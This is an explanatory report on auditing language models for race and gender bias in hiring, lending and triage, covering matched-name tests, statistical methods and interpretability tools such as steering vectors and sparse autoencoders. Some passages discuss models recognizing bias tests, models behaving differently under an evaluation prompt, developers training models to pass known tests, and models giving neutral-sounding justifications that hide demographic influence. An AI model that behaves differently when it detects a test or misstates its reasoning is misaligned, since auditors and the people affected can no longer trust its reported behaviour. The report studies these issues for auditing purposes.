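The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain even without the guidelines. Auditors could also still use the four-fifths rule as a measurement, whatever legal weight agencies give it.

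To investigate the cause of a disparity, an auditor can compare applicants with similar qualifications. If Black and White license holders are selected at equal rates, the license probably explains the gap in job two. The auditor must choose these qualifications carefully, because adjusting for one can remove the disparity the audit should examine. In the case against the lender Earnest, for example, an auditor who compared only applicants from schools with the same default rate would have missed the alleged racial disparity.

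Records also omit some differences between applicants, such as the quality of a work sample. A gap that remains after adjusting for recorded differences may therefore come from the model's use of group membership or from a difference that nobody recorded. Experiments that change only the name on an application avoid this uncertainty because the qualifications stay the same.

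## Testing for disparities with matched applications

Matched-application tests, or correspondence audits, change only a signal of group membership in an application, such as the name. Researchers first used them on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used birth records to find names far more common among either White or Black babies, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and put the names on the résumés at random.

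Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience did. Better credentials increased callbacks by nearly 30 percent for résumés with White-sounding names, but by less for those with Black-sounding names.

Records of real decisions leave out some differences between applicants, and randomly assigning names to résumés keeps those differences from biasing the comparison. A strong résumé is as likely to have a Black name as a White one, so a gap in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from the names. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of people to job interviews, but the people in each pair always differed in other ways and knew the purpose of the study.

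The test measures only the effect of the name. It would have missed the racial pattern alleged against the lender Earnest, because changing an applicant's name does not change her school's default rate. In legal terms, the test can detect disparate treatment, where a decision depends on a person's perceived race or sex, but not disparate impact.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method to find out which companies discriminate. They sent 83,000 applications to 108 companies, in the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later compared with the pymetrics records. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. After allowing for false alarms, they identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black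 applicants. Men and women had about the same reply rate overall, because some companies favored men and others favored women. They suggest that regulators could use such results to decide which companies to investigate, though it is unclear whether the results alone would win a discrimination case.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

An auditor can send a language model the same résumé under two names in separate conversations, so that neither version affects the model's response to the other. A recruiter who received both versions might notice that they match.

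In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models with matched applications to 6,006 real entry-level job postings. They made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each posting, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

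Only the pairs with different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, said yes to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test compares this split with the one that chance would produce. If the name made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should have split about evenly, with 698 on each side, give or take about 19. A count of 953 is far outside that range. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error here is about 0.16 points. It would have been about 0.46 if the model had judged two unrelated groups of 24,024 candidates and approved half of each.

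None of the other thirteen models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps would not be significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women, using thirteen of the models and 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men, ten models favored women and two showed no significant gap. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

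| Model | Advantage for White names | Advantage for men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | not significant |
| GPT-5.4 mini | not significant | not significant |

Models that favored Black names also tended to favor women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models with human values shifted both preferences. The relationship is loose, though, since Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap. The study included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it cannot show whether that model's preference for White names was typical of the time.

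Most of these gaps are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 53 percent of Black-named candidates and 50 percent of White-named candidates, the impact ratio is 0.94. A matched-application test can therefore show that a name affects decisions even when the selection rates would not count as adverse impact.

### Why audits disagree

Other recent work has also found a preference for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap.

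Many audits have found the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes several, including one in which models gave the least favorable advice about people with names associated with Black women. Results sometimes differ even for the same model. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among several candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time.

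The wording of a job advertisement can also change which group a model favors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favored non-White candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language and penalized them when it used language about cultural fit. In that study, the models were told each candidate's group explicitly.

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that much of the disagreement comes from how auditors ask the question. Fourteen models assessed 600 requests for financial help, written to resemble GoFundMe appeals. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When they ranked several requests together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White claimants, and there was no significant difference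 between Black and White claimants.

Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. In transparent prompts, the requests were identical except for the names, and most models almost always gave everyone the same amount. The average racial gap was $36. In disguised prompts, each claimant had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names among the stories so that differences between the stories would balance out across groups. The average gap rose to $121.

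Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the transparent prompts as tests of bias, but acknowledges that equal shares are also the right answer to identical requests. Chance may also explain part of the increase. The figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences add to the average instead of canceling out, and they can be far larger when the stories vary. Even the larger gap was small compared with the effect of the stories. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

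### Testing the explanation in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the direction of disparities in hiring, lending and medical triage also depends on the format. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with open weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In each field, they combined 12 invented profiles with 40 names that signaled four racial groups and two genders. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

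Before collecting any data, the researchers chose their main test: whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring changes direction between ratings and rankings. It did not, and the estimated difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons of three racial groups with White names, and of women with men, in each field and format. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

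These results do not rule out a small preference for Black names. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White ones, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092 before the correction. The estimate in lending was almost the same. The hiring difference is about half of what Lukk found for charity requests, and in the same direction. It hardly affected who would get an interview, since the rates of yes answers differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

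When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the five models Lukk's charity requests, the estimates pointed in the same directions as the original results, but neither was significant. Something about the charity requests may therefore produce the reversal. Another possible reason is that Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while earlier audits made models rank equal applications.

### Position, composition and recognition

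The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two was not significant. If an auditor always listed the White name first, a model that ignored names could appear to favor White applicants by more than the 0.067 positions that Lukk found. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing every racial group in each position equally often.

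An auditor cannot correct for position by subtracting a standard amount, because the direction of the effect can vary between models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four other models to choose the better of two résumés. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Such a model can lead an employer to choose the weaker candidate because of résumé order, even if it treats every group alike. Roy and colleagues also tested surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and found no significant overall effect.

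The applications must also be balanced across groups. In one follow-up test, Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications more often than they did White names. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower under a reworded instruction, but when they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only −0.01.

They also showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new conversation and asked what the request was for. Without any suggested answers, the models described 89 percent of the transparent rankings as tests of fairness or bias. The models had given tied ranks in every transparent ranking, but they also gave ties every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and called 89 percent of those fairness tests too. The ties may simply be the correct response to equal applications, rather than a sign that models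 hide their preferences when they recognize a test. Lukk had argued that equal treatment was specific to race and gender because models did not give equal amounts when the reasons for need differed. A hobby is a better comparison because it gives the model no good reason to prefer anyone.

When asked an open question about the disguised rankings, the models mentioned fairness testing only 2 percent of the time. When the question listed possible purposes, they chose fairness testing 70 percent of the time, but they also chose it 74 percent of the time for similar rankings with no racial contrast, so the list evidently suggested the answer. Even the open question shows only how a model describes a request afterward, which may differ from what it recognized while ranking.

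### How small an effect a null result can exclude

When a test finds no significant disparity, the auditor can check whether it was sensitive enough by planting a disparity of known size in the results and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
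| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected disparities of 0.25 or more, but the intervals for the two smaller disparities include zero. The check tests only the analysis, not whether a model associated the names with race.

An equivalence test gives a more exact answer. The auditor first chooses a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter, and presumes that the true effect is at least that large. If the data reject this presumption in both directions, the effect must be smaller than the margin. In practice, the auditor calculates

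estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

and checks whether the whole range lies within the margin. This range is a 90 percent confidence interval, and the chance of wrongly declaring the effect smaller than the margin is at most 5 percent.

For hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the size of Lukk's ranking penalty. Their original estimate for Black names was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.09. This gave a range of about −0.12 to 0.18, so the test was inconclusive. After they sent 3,000 more ranking requests, the estimate was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a range of about −0.04 to 0.05. This excludes a gap between Black and White names as large as the margin. They fixed the margin beforehand but decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result.

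For rankings, the study excludes a penalty of 0.067 positions only in hiring. An effect would have to be at least 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so the study neither found nor excluded a penalty of 0.067 in those fields. For ratings, the results in all three fields exclude an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian names, but the equivalence test compared Black names with White ones, so a penalty of that size for Asian names remains possible even in hiring.

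### Agents that act and request information

Besides scoring applications, a model working as an agent may ask one applicant for extra documents and approve another immediately. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tried to measure such differences in hiring, lending and triage. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, using names that signaled White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The models decided directly, after an instruction to reason step by step, after simulating a debate between two reviewers, or with the option of requesting more information.

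Even a model that ignores names will show a gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores, because its scores vary from one call to the next. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the expected gap among six scores is about 2.25 times the expected gap between two. An earlier version of *AgentFairBench* compared a six-group gap with the difference between two repeated calls and got a ratio of about 2.4. It took this as evidence of substantial disparity, although nearly all of the ratio was due to the number of groups.

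Morla and colleagues now use a randomization test instead. They shuffle the group labels among the six versions of each profile thousands of times and count how often the shuffled group averages are as far apart as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, field and instruction, four, all in hiring, showed a significant difference after correction. In each, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. Gao and colleagues found the same direction in most newer models. But the test shows only that the groups differ, and the researchers identified the lowest group after seeing the results.

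In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced White men's applications 50 percent of the time and Black women's 65 percent, an impact ratio of 0.77. It was the only one of the 34 with a ratio below 0.8. This result is based on just 24 invented profiles, so it justifies further testing but does not establish adverse impact.

The requests for information showed no significant disparity. In hiring, Claude Haiku's replies included requests for more information about Black women 17 percent of the time and about three other groups 8 percent of the time, but differences this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.78). The model never received the information it requested, because it gave its decision in the same reply. The other conditions also used single replies, so the study provides little evidence about agents that carry out many steps, such as searching for an applicant's past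 work or writing to former employers, over which disparities could build up.

### Reducing the number of queries

Matched tests of language models are cheap. A full run of *AgentFairBench*, with 1,080 decisions, costs about $2.20 on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, ruling out small effects takes many more queries, and a company may limit how many an outside auditor can make.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far. Their method trains two small stand-in models to fit the audited model's known answers, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the inputs where the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until the two gaps are close.

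The method needed 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02 on a classifier of toxic comments that had deliberately been made biased, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. The reduction was smaller when GPT-4.1 mini identified people's professions from biographies, with 340 queries instead of 1,748. The true gaps there were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

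Hartmann and colleagues measured differences in accuracy between groups, which requires the correct answer for each input. They did not test matched applications, and the same query savings may not occur there, because pairing already reduces the number of queries needed and many of the disputed effects are very small.

### Names as signals of group membership

A name may signal more than race or gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers might be responding to social class by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Morla and colleagues found that people and models identified the intended race of every name tested, but that the social status they associated with a name closely followed race. Two models also rated Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad 70 and 100 percent of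 the time, compared with at most 10 percent for Black and White names. A penalty for Hispanic names could therefore reflect perceived immigration status.

Names can also be too weak a signal. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check how strongly their models associated each name with a group, so some of their null results could mean that the models made little use of the names. Other signals can produce different results. Lukk cites research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly, but made very negative associations when dialect was the only hint of race in a text.

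Real applications contain many such clues, including schools, clubs and ways of writing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that résumés stripped of identifying details can still reveal demographic identity to language models. A screening system could therefore pass a name test and still penalize membership in a women's sports club. Auditors can test other signals by changing one at a time, but a club or a dialect is harder than a name to change without affecting how qualified the applicant seems.

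### Invented applicants and real ones

Invented applications give the auditor control, but they may not resemble the ones a system will receive. Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real job seekers' résumés and altered them. Some auditors now have a language model write the applications. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the staffing company ManpowerGroup warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that when the model changes the group signal, it may also change how qualified the applicant seems. The decision can be unrealistic too. A clinician who reviewed *AgentFairBench* objected to some of its triage cases because triage assigns patients a priority rather than turning them away.

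Like any behavior rate, the measured gap also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose a name matters only for borderline candidates and lowers their chance of selection by 10 percentage points. If 20 percent of the auditor's profiles are borderline, the test will show an average gap of 2 points. If 60 percent of an employer's applicants are borderline, the gap in use will be 6 points. The test would correctly show that names affect decisions but underestimate the share of applicants they affect.

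The prompts in these audits are also shorter than those in real use. Gao and colleagues gave models only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, and Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias stopped working when they added realistic details. An auditor with access to an employer's past applications could instead change the names on a random sample of them and use the employer's own job descriptions and instructions. This would measure the effect of names in the employer's reference population. However, the applications would still contain other clues to group membership, some of which would contradict the new names.

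## Summarizing behavior with interpretability methods

A name is only one of many clues to race or gender in an application, and an auditor who can change only the text has to test each clue separately. Interpretability methods work instead with a model's internal activations. Auditors can use them to describe behavior by labeling the concepts in thousands of replies and counting how often each one occurs, which requires only the replies. They can also test what a model's decisions depend on by changing its activations and seeing whether the decisions change, but this requires white-box access.

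### The case for white-box access

As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the most advanced models had been black-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits miss too much. Auditors can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. If a chatbot doesn't answer a dangerous request, an auditor with black-box access cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.

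With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the results to search for inputs that produce harmful outputs. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities return, since a few examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

Auditors can also check whether a model has the information it would need to misbehave. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Output tests can show only that it did not do so in the cases tried. If a classifier trained on the model's activations could not identify which users had called themselves conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. If the classifier could identify them, that would be only weak evidence of pandering, because a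 capable chatbot probably keeps track of what users say about themselves whether or not it panders to them. To find out, the auditor would have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answers change.

The argument for white-box access is strongest for rare and worst-case failures. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors cannot guarantee how a black-box system will behave from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. Random sampling from the reference population supplies that assumption when the aim is to estimate an average rate. This fits the earlier result from Goyal and colleagues, who found that internal access hardly improved estimates of a gap between groups unless the company tampered with the answers.

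Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest a remote interface that runs the auditor's tests without letting anyone copy the weights. Auditors could write those tests on a mock model first. Alternatively, auditors could work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

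### Describing replies with labeled features

A language model's activation for each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the original activation, a is the longer list, x̂ is a reconstruction of x from a, and σ is a function that helps keep most entries of a at zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of a are nonzero. Each entry of a is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of dogs.

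In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use these features to find differences between models' replies:

1. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every reply, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features records which ones are active.
2. A language model labels a feature after reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not.
3. For each feature, the researchers calculate the share of each model's replies in which it is active. They subtract the highest share among the comparison models from the share for the model of interest.
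4. A language model turns the 200 features with the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses about behavior.
5. A model judge checks every reply for each hypothesized behavior, which gives the final rates.

The reader model supplies all the activations, so an auditor needs only black-box access to the audited model, which can be any model, including closed ones such as Grok-4 and GPT-5. For the same reason, the features describe the text of the audited model's replies and provide no evidence about how that model produced them.

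Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences. In one test, they compared descriptions of films in one genre with those of other films. In another, they compared chatbot replies with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in one of 13 tones. GPT-5 then compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For a casual tone, the top feature was informal slang, which scored 1. For an imaginative tone, it was groups gathering to share stories, which scored 0.

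A simpler method, asking GPT-5 to describe the difference in a sentence, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. The features therefore offered no clear gain in accuracy on these two tests. Their advantage is in larger comparisons, because the reader model processes each reply only once. To generate hypotheses about how three models each differed from nine others, the feature method used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods that used only language models needed 25.3 and 27.5 million. With only two sets of replies to compare, the feature method used about half as many tokens as the others. Across all the comparisons, the language-model methods used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. In the larger comparisons, the judge also confirmed more of the hypotheses that came from features.

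One of those comparisons covered how Grok-4 and nine other leading models of the time replied to 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4's rate of offering further help was 46 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5, which had the next highest rate. Jiang and colleagues also report a 20-point gap in clarifying ambiguities. For example, one riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket, and answered several possible versions of the question. One of the language-model methods also found the difference in offers of further help, with almost the same gap.

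Jiang and colleagues used the same approach to compare Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to 2,000 programming problems with and without a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated. The evaluation prompt raised the share of replies with structured, step-by-step analysis by 22 percentage points. A prompt stating that the model was in real use had a similar effect, raising the share that broke the problem into steps by 18 points. Most of the change may therefore come from having any such system prompt, rather than from evaluation awareness.

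Features can also help trace a behavior to training data. In 10,000 examples used to train the open model Tulu 3, features for mathematics in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. Jiang and colleagues found that many of the answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct." They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even in answers to programming questions.

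### Errors in feature counts

A feature may respond to only some of the text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated each feature, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts did not explain these failures, since human reviewers judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it. Features responded to a smaller share of the new texts in autoencoders with more features.

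Missed cases can create a false difference between models. Suppose two models each ask for clarification in 30 percent of their replies but word their questions differently. If a feature activates on 80 percent of one model's questions and 40 percent of the other's, it will be active in 24 percent of the first model's replies and 12 percent of the second's. The judge in the last step can correct this error if it recognizes both styles, but it will miss any behavior that no feature picked up, because it checks only the hypotheses it receives.

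The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used may miss some behaviors. It came from the company Goodfire, which had removed many features related to harmful content, and those features would especially interest a safety auditor. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had labels. The interface also accepted at most 2,048 tokens, far too few for the record of a long agent task.

Chance is another source of error. Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a gap of more than 1 percentage point. If a behavior appears in about 10 percent of 1,000 replies from each of two models, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1 point could easily be due to chance. The method also picks out the largest of thousands of differences and then measures them on the same replies, which tends to exaggerate them. An auditor can avoid this exaggeration by generating hypotheses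 from one set of replies and having the judge check them on another. Gaps as large as those for Grok-4 would almost certainly remain.

### Testing what decisions depend on

To test whether a concept affects a model's decisions, an auditor can change how strongly the concept is present in the model's activations. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes how. Suppose a bank requires that its model's credit ratings not depend on gender. The auditor first runs the model on a separate set of texts about women and men. The auditor then computes a steering vector v, which is the difference between the activations for the two kinds of text, with each text weighted by how strongly the model associates it with one gender.

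The auditor then removes explicit mentions of gender from the loan applications and runs the model on them. During each run, the auditor replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is the direction of v with length 1, and ρ measures how far h already leans toward one gender. Subtracting ρv̂ makes the activation neutral. The auditor then varies λ from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, in steps of 0.2, and records the model's output each time. The slope of a straight line through the results is the model's average sensitivity S. The model meets the requirement if |S| is no larger than a threshold ε that the auditor has set. For something the model should take into account, such as grades in college admissions, the auditor can require that |S| be at least ε.

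Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on small open models in four tasks:

- deciding whether to convict a defendant, or to impose a death sentence, when the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said or written
- rating 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks
- deciding whether a university should admit an applicant
- answering medical exam questions about patients.

For comparison, they ran black-box tests that changed the text. In admissions and medicine, both methods found gaps of less than one percentage point for most models. This is a useful check because it shows that steering does not find a large dependence everywhere.

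The two methods disagreed more in the other tasks. When the researchers changed the stated gender in loan applications, Llama 3.1 8B rated women as bad risks 0.7 points less often than men. With steering, its sensitivity was 5.1 points in the same direction. The gap was largest for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. Changing a defendant's words from White Mainstream English to African American Language raised its conviction rate by 2.9 points, but steering toward the model's representation of Black identity gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points.

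Cyberey and colleagues then repeated the courtroom test with different materials. In a second black-box test, the prompt stated the defendant's race. They also computed a second steering vector from other texts. Positive figures mean more convictions for Black defendants, in percentage points:

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
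| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

The two steering vectors give results in the same direction for every model, which Cyberey and colleagues take as a sign that steering is more robust than changing the text. But for Saul-7B, one vector's result is four times as large as the other's. More importantly, all four models convicted less often when the prompt stated that the defendant was Black, the opposite of what steering suggests. The researchers think this is probably because the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in the dataset. That could distort the dialect test, but it does not explain such a large drop when the prompt states the defendant's race.

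Another possible explanation is that safety training has made models cautious when a prompt mentions race, and steering bypasses that caution. This would resemble the difference Hofmann and colleagues found between how models respond to direct questions about race and how they respond to hints from dialect. If so, both results are accurate, but they apply to different kinds of input. An auditor who reported only the steering result would still mislead a court whose documents state the defendant's race.

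### Whether real inputs have the same effect

The main objection to steering is that it may put a model into a state that no real input would produce. A car's steering might fail if someone bent the axle, but this would not show that the car is unsafe on ordinary roads. Cyberey and colleagues therefore looked for real inputs with the same effect. They added first names to the loan applications, using American birth records to find out how strongly each name signaled gender. They then compared how often the models gave women and men a bad credit rating. Negative figures mean fewer bad ratings for women, in percentage points:

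| Model | Names about 90 percent or more one gender | Most strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.3 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.0 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −0.4 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

This is good evidence that the dependence on gender is real. Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, gave women slightly more bad ratings when the application stated gender, but the effect was the opposite both when names indicated gender and under steering. Steering therefore correctly predicted the direction of an effect that the first black-box test missed.

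Steering is a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. For Llama, the gap falls from 4.3 points to 1.3 when the comparison includes names that are slightly less one-sided. The steering figure is also the change for one unit of λ, and the full range from masculine to feminine covers two units. If the effect is linear, steering Llama across that range would change its ratings by about 10 points, more than twice the gap for any set of names. Cyberey and colleagues ran this check only for credit ratings, so the result of 19.7 points for Saul-7B has not yet been confirmed with real inputs.

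A second check asked whether steering accidentally changed other information about the applicants. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a model's ratings each variable explained by itself, using

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

where y is the rating and xᵢ is a variable such as credit history. For Llama, credit history explained 33 percent of the variation without any information about gender and 34 percent with steering. None of the main variables changed by more than one percentage point in any model, while adding names changed some of them by up to seven. Steering on gender therefore left the models' use of financial information almost intact. This does not show, however, that a real application would ever push the model as far toward one gender.

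An auditor could address that by measuring where real applications fall along the steering vector. If women's and men's applications differ by 0.2 units of λ on average, and the sensitivity is 5.1 points per unit, the expected gap in ratings would be about 1 point. The threshold should apply to this expected gap if the requirement concerns gaps in actual use. The auditor should also repeat the test with several vectors. Ministral's sensitivity was 2.4 points with one gender vector and 0.9 with another, so with a threshold of 2 points it would fail with the first vector and pass with the second.

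### Removing race and gender from a model's activations

An auditor can also remove the difference between groups, rather than push a model toward one group, and see whether a disparity disappears. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models job applications matched to test for race or gender bias, along with one of four instructions to avoid bias. The models showed little bias when the prompts were short and simple.

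The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a culture description from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Despite the instructions against bias, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Every significant gap favored Black candidates over White ones or women over men. This happened in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and in open ones. When models explained their reasoning before deciding, they gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal the influence of race or gender.

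To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average activation for each of two groups and took the direction between the averages. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v + (b − v · u)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. Suppose activations average 7 along this direction for Black candidates and 3 for White candidates, so the midpoint is 5. If an application produces a value of 6.5, the edit lowers it to 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

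The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5, although the researchers had computed the directions from simple invented scenarios rather than résumés. It changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in settings where the models had shown no bias. On a standard test of general knowledge, the scores of Gemma 2 and Mistral fell by less than 0.5 percent, and those of the Gemma 3 models fell by 1 to 3.7 percent.

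The objection about artificial states applies less to this experiment, because the disparity first appeared with realistic prompts and an unaltered model. The edit then showed that the disparity depended on a particular direction in the activations. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names that listed membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Emory. The models again showed bias, but the cause was unclear because the colleges also differ in prestige. Removing the race direction greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

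Low disparity in the edited model doesn't show that the version an employer already uses has low disparity. A regulator could still ask a company to make this edit as a diagnostic. If the disparity remained afterward, the model's representation of race along that direction would probably not be the main cause.

### Comparing a new model with a reference panel

Every sparse autoencoder has its own set of features, so an auditor who trains one for each new model has to label thousands of features again and can't directly tell which ones are unusual. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one autoencoder on several models together and call its labeled features an atlas. To add a new model, they keep the atlas fixed and fit only a set of weights that reconstructs the new model's activations from the existing features. They then train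 a second, smaller autoencoder on the part of the activations that the atlas doesn't reconstruct. Its features represent what is unusual about the new model compared with the models used to build the atlas.

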